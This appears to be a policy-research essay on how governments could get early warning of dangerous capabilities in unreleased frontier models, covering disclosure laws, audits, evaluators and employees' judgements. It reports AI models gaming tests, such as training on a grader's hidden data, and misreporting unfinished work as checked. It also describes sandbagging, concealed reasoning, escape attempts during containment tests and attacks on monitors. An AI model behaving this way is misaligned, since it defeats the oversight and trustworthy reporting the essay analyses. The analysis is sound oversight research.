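Illinois goes furthest. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House changes to the text the Senate passed. Every year from 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor who has expertise in frontier safety and no financial interest in the company. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes.

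These audits check whether the company has complied with the law. An auditor could find that a lab skipped a hacking test its framework required, or that it misrepresented the result. She does not have to run the test herself or decide whether the company set its threshold too high. The audited duties include the quarterly summaries and the ban on false statements, so she could compare a summary with the results behind it, which no state official can do. But the state gets her report with the company's permitted redactions, possibly many months after the summary.

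### The voluntary channels

Testing by a government body can reveal far more than a lab's summary. When AISI tested Astra before release, its staff could watch what the model did instead of reading what OpenAI wrote about it, and could choose follow-up tests when a result surprised them. CAISI offers the US government the same advantage, but both bodies still depend on labs for access.

A US executive order of June 2026 adds a voluntary review up to 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners. This gives officials some time before outsiders can use the model. But because the review is tied to release, a lab could use a model internally for six months before giving it to partners, comply fully, and still leave the government uninformed for the first five months. A model that the lab never shares would not trigger a review at all.

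The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the Associated Press described it as a way for the companies to "self-police". An auditor who reports to the board may well make a company more careful, but officials learn about a new capability only if the findings also reach them.

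The most ambitious voluntary idea is to embed evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with continuing access to its models and staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see a model change from week to week, which neither quarterly reports nor pre-release tests allow. To decide how much to rely on an evaluator, officials would need to know whether she has started work, can see every internal model, and may go to the government without the company's permission. If her contract allows her to report only to the company, she may know as much as an employee and be just as constrained.

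METR's recent work, as described by Charnock and colleagues, shows some of what such access can achieve. METR staff member David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR also carried out the first assessment of internal-use risk to cover several companies, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their strongest internal models. METR published its report, so officials could read it. However, these projects had an end date, so they would not have covered a model that a lab finished the following month.

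### An example: a hacking threshold on the first day of a quarter

Suppose on 1 April 2027 an unreleased model crosses its developer's threshold for autonomous hacking. The developer counts as large under all three state laws, and its staff already use the model for their work. It plans to give the model to trusted partners on 1 June, and nothing has gone wrong so far.

| Date | Event | What an official learns |
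|---|---|---|
| 1 April | The model passes the threshold | Nothing by law; CAISI or AISI may get a briefing or access if the lab offers it |
| 4 April | 72 hours have passed | Nothing, because a test result is not a critical safety incident |
| 2 May | Earliest start of the review under the executive order | Possibly a good deal, if the lab takes part |
| 1 June | Trusted partners get the model | Summaries of the risk assessments and their results, in a public report with permitted redactions |
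| 30 June | The quarter ends | A confidential summary, if the lab files that day |
| 2028 | Illinois's audits begin | Whether the lab followed its own framework that year |

In this case the public report comes a month before the confidential one. The company must publish its report by the time it deploys the model, and the law counts giving the model to outsiders as deployment unless they mainly develop or evaluate it. If the lab cancelled the June release, officials would get neither the public report nor the federal review. The first document the law entitles them to would then be the quarterly summary, three months after the test.

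In the worst case, a test result arrives on the first day of a quarter and goes unreported for three months. If results arrived at random and every lab filed on the last day of the quarter, the average wait would be about 45 days, but three months is still a long time at the current pace of progress.

Governments would hear sooner if there were an incident. Suppose that on 10 April the model tricks the company's monitoring during ordinary work, and the lab immediately concludes that this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The lab would have to tell New York and Illinois by 13 April and California by 25 April. The states would learn that the model had deceived its developer, but the lab could leave the hacking score from nine days earlier out of its short statement, and an official would then have to ask about it.

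The lab could tell everyone immediately, as OpenAI did with Astra. An employee who knew of the test could also tell an official on 1 April. In the example, that would be two months before the first report the law requires, or three months if there were no release.

### What stays out of view

Even if every company complies fully, officials do not routinely receive the test data behind a summary. A model that fails a hacking test after an afternoon of effort may pass after engineers spend a month giving it better tools and more attempts. If the summary reports only the failure, an official cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out.

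Officials also see little of what happens between reports. A lab might finish a model in April, use it to help train a better one in May and stop using it in June. The lab's summary could describe the risks of internal use in general terms without mentioning the first model. Registration would not reveal the first model either. Morrison Foerster lists contact and ownership details for Illinois, and these, like New York's, identify the developer and not its models.

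The largest omission is probably anything the company does not regard as a catastrophic risk. For example, staff might notice that a model can now do a week of their research in an afternoon. Unless someone at the lab connects this with one of the outcomes in the statute, the company may have no assessment of it to summarise. Officials would have no grounds to call the company dishonest, because it would have reported what the law required.

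### Why companies disclose so little

Companies have real reasons for caution, which Charnock and colleagues describe. Knowing how a lab divides its computing power would help its competitors. A description of the safeguards around an internal model could help a hacker, or the model itself, get past them. If one lab revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, rivals might rush to do the same. Labs may also fear disclosing facts that reflect badly on them.

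The paper proposes giving the public a short, redacted account and giving regulators and trusted evaluators the sensitive details through the secure channels that auditors already use. This deals well with the fear of racing, because rivals would not see the detailed reports. It deals less well with leaks, because a state office that held detailed accounts of several labs' hacking models would attract spies, and each new recipient adds a risk. But officials cannot judge a warning unless some of them hold such details.

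Charnock and colleagues propose a table of questions about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of internal models. It asks, for example, how these models score on tests related to AI research, how long they work without human direction and roughly how many employees have access. Because answering everything would be a burden, the paper picks out four questions as most urgent:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for in its models, and how would it respond to them?
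2. How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models in areas that matter for safety?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

The second question is the most useful for early warning, since the table gives a sudden jump in hacking ability as an example of what to report. The answer would also reveal an unusually capable research model even if the company saw no catastrophic risk in it. The paper proposes that companies answer every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. In the April example, an official might hear within days if the lab started using the model for new work after the test, but a new test score alone might not count as a change in use. Adding a large jump in capability as a trigger would fix this, but companies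 could then argue about what counts as large.

Even with better questions, companies could give false or incomplete answers. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check, though they think the incentive to mislead is weak because written reports create a record that regulators can use later. That seems right when a release or an accident will eventually test the company's claim. If a model stays inside the company and causes no visible accident, the record is useful only if someone who knows the model compares it with the facts. Charnock and colleagues also warn that pressure to publish may discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely. The state laws could have a similar effect, because a lab that investigates a vague worry about a model creates an assessment that it then has to summarise.

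## Which employees can observe a dangerous capability

Someone who knows an unreleased model can tell whether its maker has described it honestly, but few employees know more than part of it. A researcher who watches a training run, a tester who gives the model hacking problems and an engineer who has it write code see different things, and a recruiter at the same company may see none of them. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes the sources of the Axios report as people "familiar with internal discussions", which could mean people who ran the tests or people who only heard about them.

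### What each group sees

The table is approximate because labs divide the work differently and one person can belong to several groups. Red-team staff attack a model or its safeguards to find weaknesses.

| Group | What they see first-hand | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training researchers | Loss curves and the scores of checkpoints, before training ends | Which practical abilities an improvement will bring |
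| Evaluation and red-team staff | Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | Abilities for which nobody has written a test |
| Engineers and researchers who use the model daily | How well it does their own work | Abilities their work never calls for |
| Security and monitoring staff | Blocked actions, alerts and incident logs | Impressive work that breaks no rule |
| Executives and board members | Summaries from the other groups | Whatever the summaries leave out |
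| Contractors and outside evaluators | The models and data that their agreement covers | Everything else |

Training researchers get the earliest signal, but it is hard to read. During pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, they track its loss on text that was kept out of the training data. For N tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

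where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L, so log-perplexity is just L. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts L at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the right token rose from 37% to 40%, and then to about 45% or more.

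Somewhere between the last two figures, OpenAI's models became very good at hacking and mathematics. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels. A researcher who watched the loss fall to 0.8 knew that she had a stronger model, but she could not tell from the curve that it would find flaws in well-protected systems. A flat curve can also mislead her. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure despite being nearly three years apart, because most of the progress between them came from later stages of training and from reasoning.

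Evaluation staff can connect a result to a specific danger, which makes them the most useful witnesses for many purposes. Their head start over other employees may be short. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview (whether it behaves as its developers intend) before wide internal use. Testers may have worked with earlier checkpoints, but a large share of employees could start noticing the model's capabilities a day later.

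OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a more gradual widening of access to a model. In the research stage, staff train, test and use the model in sandboxes, and it must pass a safety review before employees in general use it for practical work. Fewer employees can therefore observe a capability that appears in the research stage. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about these stages, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board. The board members are probably better placed than anyone to reach a senator, but they know the model largely through documents that other people wrote.

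Outside evaluators can sometimes see more than most employees. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which took about eleven weeks, Anthropic shared benchmark scores of unreleased models and its own estimates of progress, and let METR interview its researchers. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated how much development was speeding up. An employee who had seen only the public version could not have caught this.

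However, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

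Evaluators can also review one model when a more capable one already exists. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, written in spring 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. It did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which already existed and was much more capable.

Anthropic's planned embedded evaluators will get access comparable to that of its own employees, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. How much they could see depends greatly on which employees the company means. An evaluator with an ordinary product engineer's access would see far less than METR did, while one with the evaluation team's access might see a dangerous result the day it came in.

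### How a capability first shows itself

The clearest sign of a dangerous capability is a jump in a test score. OpenAI's evaluation staff almost certainly knew before anyone else that Astra had become better at hacking, because their work produced the finding.

Some changes show only across a series of scores. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. With these models included, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, which bears directly on the automation of AI research. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. An engineer who used only the newest model would have known that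 it was good but could not have seen the speed-up. The researchers who keep the company's index of scores would have seen it first, followed by the executives they report to.

Seeing the internal scores gives employees only a limited advantage over officials who read what labs publish. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone are consistent with Mythos being a single step up while progress otherwise continued at its old rate, whereas the internal models rule this out. But Anthropic had already put the acceleration at about 1.7 in a published system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards, and that figure lies well inside METR's interval. An official who had read the card would have had nearly the right number, with more doubt about it.

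Employees can also notice a capability when their daily work goes unexpectedly well. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic reported Claude Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. By the autumn, employees using the strongest internal model told METR that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. These employees would have noticed the change well before anyone surveyed them.

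Each employee sees only her own speed, but the pace of the whole company also depends on other things, such as computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress through productivity alone would take a gain roughly ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at about a fivefold speed-up of researchers' work. By Redwood's estimate, a real fourfold gain would nearly double the rate of progress, while by Anthropic's it would hardly matter. An engineer could report her own experience accurately and still leave an official unsure which estimate was right.

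In their daily work, employees also see only the abilities they have a use for. Labs employ many programmers, so an advance in coding or AI research will not stay hidden for long, but a dangerous biological capability could go unnoticed. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, described both cases to a Senate subcommittee (Saunders 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). He had trained for years for an international computer science competition, so he could compare OpenAI's new o1 model with himself when it reached gold-medal level. The same model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat, and he warned that developers might miss such a capability without rigorous testing. An engineer has no reason to ask a model about pathogens for her work, and she might be questioned if she did. A government worried about biological weapons should therefore want to hear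 from the evaluation team and the outside biologists that team consults, while for automated research almost any technical employee might be able to give warning.

Which employees can first notice an incident depends on what the model did. The scanner that blocked OpenAI's long-running model produces the kind of alert that security staff follow. When the same model posted its results on GitHub, whoever was waiting for them on Slack was probably the first person who could have noticed. An incident that sets off no alarm may go unnoticed by everyone at the lab, as in the first days after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools, so its monitoring staff should be the first to notice more often than before.

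### Restricted access

Labs limit access to their models mainly to prevent theft of the weights. Saunders testified that for long periods he or hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. No government should want labs to return to such weak security so that more employees can observe dangerous capabilities. Labs now make real sacrifices to prevent theft. Business Today reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining for one recent model to strengthen its security.

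A lab can protect a model's weights without reducing the number of employees who can observe a dangerous capability. An employee using an ordinary chat window can watch the model break into a test network without being able to copy the model. The lab could therefore deny nearly everyone access to the weights and still let thousands of people use the model.

The two aims conflict when using the model is itself dangerous. An employee with an unrestricted hacking model can do damage without stealing anything, and even a test score may be useful to a spy. So a lab has the strongest reasons to restrict use of the models that governments would most like to hear about.

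Restricting access to a model can make employees less likely to notice a dangerous capability, but the effect depends on who keeps access. Suppose 400 employees use a model and each has a 1% chance of noticing a particular capability in a given month, independently of the others. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.99^400, or about 98%. If the lab cuts the group to 20 similar people, the chance falls to 18%. If those 20 are instead testers looking for that capability, each with a 30% chance of noticing it, the chance is above 99.9%. These numbers are invented, and colleagues who run the same tests will tend to miss the same things. Still, a few testers can notice more than a much larger group of ordinary users. But only those 20 people could then tell anyone about the capability, and the company knows who they are.

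Stix and colleagues propose tiers of access based on what each employee needs and possibly on security clearance. They also propose that companies share a model's capabilities, evaluations and safeguards with selected staff and government agencies before internal use begins. The two measures make sense together, because officials would get directly some of the information they lose when fewer employees can see the model. If companies adopted only the tiers, governments would be worse informed than before.

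There is little public evidence on how strictly labs separate their teams. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose how many employees have access to a model, how senior those employees are, and any tiers of access. An official would then at least know whether ten people or a thousand could have seen a given model.

Secrecy can also make it hard to tell whether two accounts describe the same model. METR refers to Anthropic's unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and understands that the company uses different codenames internally. An employee who wanted to correct METR's account of Model 3 might not be sure which model it was, and an official who heard about one of these models under its internal name could mistake it for an additional model.

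Former employees can't observe what happens inside a lab after they leave. Saunders had already resigned when OpenAI announced o1, so he knew about that model only from what the company published. His account of the company's security came from his time there, and such practices change more slowly than models do. Someone who left six months ago may know little about what a lab's newest model can do but still be an excellent source on how the lab runs its tests.

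### When AI agents do the research

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research people no longer do directly. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, so on roughly two thirds it does large parts under close human direction. People are still involved in every area the company measured.

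In August, about 30,000 agents (copies of the model working through tasks with some independence) were doing research and engineering at any one time on just one of Anthropic's internal platforms. If 3,000 people were supervising them, a number chosen only for illustration, each would have ten agents working day and night.

A supervisor in that position sees her instruction and the result. She may well notice that the result is surprisingly good, but she is less likely to notice how the agent got there, which is often where a dangerous capability would show. OpenAI's long-running model logged into an employee's other machines, which the employee would not have learned from the finished task alone. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to review less code.

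Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measures to track whether oversight keeps pace as AI takes over more research, including how researchers spend their time. That measure would help show how many employees are in a position to observe a dangerous capability. If staff spent fewer and fewer hours reading what models did, that number would be falling too, even if the headcount stayed the same.

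Automation also produces records that human researchers did not leave. An automated monitor checks every action by Anthropic's agents before it takes effect. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system looks at transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a human.

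Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. That implies between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, so people read roughly one in every one or two million through this route. The true share is higher because engineers also read some of their own agents' transcripts, but nearly all of Claude's work at Anthropic leaves a record that no person has read.

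Which transcripts reach humans matters as much as how many do. Monitors of this kind look for threats and bad behaviour. An agent that uses only ordinary commands to solve in an hour a research problem that would take a person a month should not trigger an alert. The 50 transcripts that humans see each week are therefore likely to show Claude's misbehaviour and may reveal little about its capabilities.

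AI is also taking over some of the testing. OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or get past security boundaries. If one succeeds, a log will record the method before any employee knows about it. How soon an employee finds out depends on what the company's systems send them and whether they have time to look at it.

Logs are less useful if a model hides its reasoning. OpenAI gives the example that a model is easier to monitor if it writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat than if it leaves this out. According to Business Today's account of the Axios report, some advanced systems at OpenAI and Anthropic conceal their reasoning or give misleading explanations. The logs would still record every action, but a reader would have to infer the purpose.

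A log preserves what an engineer might half notice and then forget, so people can go back to it later. If nobody noticed in April that a model had exploited an unknown security flaw, an investigator could still find it in June by searching for that kind of action, provided the company had kept the records. She would need permission to search all the logs and would have to know what to look for. In a lab with millions of transcripts a week, she would probably also need a model to do most of the reading.

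## How accurate employees' judgements of capability are

An employee who has worked with an unreleased model can give a government a measurement ("it scored 85% on the hacking test"), a judgement ("it could replace a junior researcher") or a forecast ("the next one will be uncontrollable"). She will probably mix them, as Saunders did in his Senate testimony. He described o1's contest result, said he worried that testing could miss capabilities, and called it plausible that someone could build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, in as little as three years. The contest result was public, his doubts about the testing came from three years inside the company, and the date was his own estimate of how fast AI was advancing.

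### Measurements

Test scores are the easiest thing for an employee to report accurately, but an accurate score can still give the wrong idea of what a model can do. Scores come out too low when elicitation is weak, meaning that testers fail to bring out the model's full ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which the model had to make a piece of low-level code run faster. With Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, the best result was a 190-fold speed-up. With an experimental scaffold, the same model achieved 427-fold. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 8 hours to achieve a 200-fold speed-up and about 40 hours for a 300-fold one. One employee could therefore have accurately told an official that the model fell just short of a day's expert work, while another could have said,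 just as accurately, that it exceeded a week's.

Testing can also stop before it reaches the limits of what a model can do. The outside testers who gave Claude Mythos Preview research tasks could run only a limited number of experiments. In hacking tests, its performance was still improving when it reached the cap on how much text it could process. Anthropic presents both sets of results as lower bounds on the model's capability.

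A model may also do worse because it recognises the test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as saying that Opus 4.6 can often tell an evaluation from real use, even when it doesn't mention this in its reasoning. A model could then fail on purpose to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. There is little sign of this so far. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic saw elevated awareness of being tested. The effect is hard to measure because a model that successfully hides an ability looks just like one that lacks it.

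Test scores come out too high when the answers have leaked, the grader is broken or the model cheats. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, from 86.81% to 86.57% after a better cheating check flagged 11 answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those problems again, the model still got eight of them right. This correction was too small to affect an official's judgement, but uncaught cheating can matter much more. In one test, Mythos Preview moved its computation outside the timed part of a program, and in another it found the grader's hidden data and trained on it. Anthropic threw out the affected runs, but an employee who saw the raw results first could have reported an impressive score that was not evidence of capability.

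This problem grows as models do more of the testing and then describe the results. Anthropic looked for mistakes in 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Claude Mythos 5. In 41 of them, the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as finished or checked when it was not. In one case, while monitoring a software release, it first reported that all was well and then undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. Mythos Preview, asked to speed up some code, ran about 160 further experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, though it had written in its notes that the stable figure was about 7.58. An employee who passes on a model's number may not know whether anyone has checked it.

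Comparisons between models can also mislead. In a trial on reconstructing a difficult virus, experts helped by Opus 4.6 wrote protocols that scored 0.52 on average, while experts helped by the older Opus 4.5 had scored 0.61. But the Opus 4.5 group had four days for the task and the Opus 4.6 group had three, so the lower score does not show that the newer model was less dangerous.

Some differences in capability do not appear in test scores. On Anthropic's automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better. But when the company asked each model to plan a 24-hour protein-design project and deliver 30 designs, Mythos 5 produced all 30, while Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one run and none in the other. Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to settle much, but they led Anthropic to treat Mythos 5 as the stronger model. Someone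 who had only the test scores would have rated the two models equal or put Opus 5 slightly ahead.

### Judgements about replacing researchers

Labs ask their staff for judgements partly because the tests have become too easy. By early 2026, Opus 4.6 had passed most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability, so passing them no longer showed how close the model was to a dangerous level. The company relied mainly on a survey of its staff instead.

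Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether it was more than 50% likely that better scaffolding and tools could turn one of its models into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance roles as well as heavy users of the model. That spring, it asked 18 people a similar question about Mythos Preview.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
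|---|---|---|
| Staff asked | 16 | 18 |
| Replacement already possible | 2 | 1 |
| Possible within three months | 3 said likely | 4 gave it a 50% chance |
| Remaining respondents | 11 | 13 |
| Anthropic questioned those who gave higher answers | Yes, all five | No |

Some of the five people who gave higher answers about Opus 4.6 contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that it could replace a researcher but probably could not handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 respondents believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic did not follow up with respondents about Mythos Preview, but wrote that it suspected the numbers would have come down again if it had.

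The follow-up interviews therefore removed every warning in the survey. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this overstated the result, because one of the five never directly said that the model fell short. METR also worried that employees might feel more pressure to play down a risk in an interview than in a survey, particularly when only those who had given alarming answers were interviewed. METR had seen only summaries of the interviews, and these gave it no reason to think the pressure had been strong.

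METR's more serious complaint was about the answer options, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 45%, the results would have been the same as if they had all put it at 1%, though a government would want to react very differently in the two cases. The wording may have biased the answers too. The survey was introduced as a main input for deciding whether the model needed stricter safeguards, and the question in the key table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

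METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. Evidence from public use is not available for an unreleased model.

The two surveys also gave nearly the same result for very different models. Before any follow-up, 31% of respondents thought Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher now or soon, compared with 28% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered a large step up. The samples are small enough that chance could explain this. Respondents may also have come to expect more of a junior researcher as the models improved. Either way, an official relying on such surveys for early warning would have received no new warning in the spring.

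Anthropic concluded that neither Mythos 5 nor Opus 5 was close to replacing its researchers, and gave its staff's daily experience as the main reason. It had said the same of Mythos Preview, calling that a qualitative judgement by the officer responsible for its safety policy and admitting that its basis was hard to explain to outsiders. Staff experience may well be the best evidence there is, but the company's assurance then rests on the kind of impression that critics distrust when an employee brings it to a government.

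Anthropic has published one check on such impressions. During the first weeks of internal use of Mythos Preview, employees claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic looked into each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had given it. Anthropic concedes that it followed up only positive claims, so it could not have found cases where staff missed something important. But if early impressions of a new model tend to run high, an employee's judgement is least reliable in the first week, when an early warning would help most.

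An employee's judgement can be unreliable when it rests on impressions. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot he had been testing, was sentient. He based this on conversations in which it talked about its feelings. Google said that its reviewers had found no support for the claim, and fired him. Lemoine had access that hardly anyone outside the company had, but more conversations could not have shown whether he was right, because a system trained on human writing can talk about feelings whether or not it has any. By contrast, if an employee says that a model wrote a working attack on a server, someone can test the claim by running the attack.

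### What METR's trial found about self-assessment

Employees often judge a model by how much it speeds up their own work. The best-known test of whether people can judge this accurately dates from early 2025, and the AI tools it used are now outdated. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each. When they could use AI, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

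Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. It had actually increased it by 19%. The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, but even at the lower end, AI had slowed the developers down when they believed it had sped them up.

The trial's participants were outside developers, not lab staff, and they were judging their own speed, not a dangerous capability. Lab employees know their models better and use much stronger ones. Still, the trial shows that people can misjudge whether a tool has helped them, even on timed work they did themselves.

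The slowdown has probably disappeared. METR (2026) ran a second study from August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before were 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 new ones were 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower). METR calls these results unreliable and thinks they understate the speedup. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand, which were probably the tasks where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The original trial still gives reason to doubt developers' self-assessments, but nobody has properly repeated the comparison with current tools.

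In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. An employee who says a model has made her three times as fast may be right about the tasks she did, even if the value of her work has not doubled.

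METR found the largest claims the least credible. Seven people had given at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value of their work. It had doubts about two others, could not judge another two, and thought that one really did have AI agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though it suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. In a separate analysis of work logs from seven of its own staff, METR (2026) estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on tasks done with Claude Code. The researcher who did the analysis believed the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

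Redwood Research raised a similar doubt about the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview. The figure could mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. It could also mean that AI was worth as much as having everyone do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, which is a far stronger claim. In that stronger sense, the Redwood author's own low-confidence guess was about 1.55. He also gave a rough formula for turning such a speed-up, S, into the overall pace of AI progress, P:

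P = (2/3) × S^0.55 + 1/3

The exponent is below one because researchers also need computing power for experiments. The final third is progress from larger training runs. A fourfold speed-up gives a pace of about 1.75 times normal, and a 1.55-fold speed-up gives about 1.2 times normal.

The formula allows a crude check on what employees said later. The twelvefold gain they reported to METR by October 2026 would imply a pace of nearly 3, but METR's own estimate of the pace, based on benchmark scores, was 1.9, which corresponds to a gain of a little under fivefold. The comparison is loose because the scores cover a whole year in which the models kept improving, and the formula's constants are guesses. Still, it suggests that employees were right that the gain was large but overestimated it, perhaps by a factor of two or more.

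### Forecasts

There is less evidence on the accuracy of employees' forecasts. A fair comparison would ask lab employees and outsiders the same question about what will happen by a set date, then check their answers against the outcome. Few public records come close to this.

Outside forecasters have sometimes been far too cautious. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions, gave AI roughly a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI specialists gave it roughly 9%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. The specialists were less wrong, which is mild evidence that being close to the technology helps, but most of them would still have told a government not to expect it. The specialists were also not a sample of lab employees.

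In METR's 2025 trial, outside experts overestimated how much AI would help, as did the developers. One possible reason for the difference from the olympiad forecasts is that olympiad problems are well defined and easy to mark, while work on a large, old codebase is neither. Anthropic similarly writes, in its discussion of Mythos 5, that abilities in real settings tend to lag behind performance on well-specified tests. If that holds for dangerous capabilities, forecasts of hacking ability may more often be too low, because it is clear whether a break-in has worked. Forecasts about biological weapons may more often be too high, because success depends on slow and messy laboratory work. This is speculative, but it would give an official a reason to adjust the two kinds of forecast differently.

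Lab insiders have also judged capabilities too cautiously, as Anthropic did with the Riemann hypothesis, despite the advantages insiders are supposed to have.

Many insider forecasts are too vague to score. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected "with high probability that models in the near future could cross" its threshold of fully automating an entry-level researcher's work. By spring, its policy used a different threshold, which covered a model able to substitute for all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or AI that dramatically speeds up progress, for example by doubling it. The company then judged that Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 all fell below the new threshold. Whether the February forecast was right depends on what "near future" meant and on a threshold the company no longer assessed in the same way. Saunders's "as little as three years" is also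 hard to score, because if nobody has built such a system by September 2027, he could fairly reply that he had only called it plausible.

An employee who warns that "the next one will be uncontrollable" is making an even harder judgement, because she has to predict how capable the next model will be, what it will try to do, and whether the safeguards will hold. She may learn something about its capability from early scores. She has to extrapolate the rest from current models, and people with the same access extrapolate differently, as Mills's sources at OpenAI and Anthropic did. A government can learn more from her if she gives the observations behind her forecast, for instance that each of the last two models escaped a sandbox that had contained its predecessor.

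### The dispute over bias

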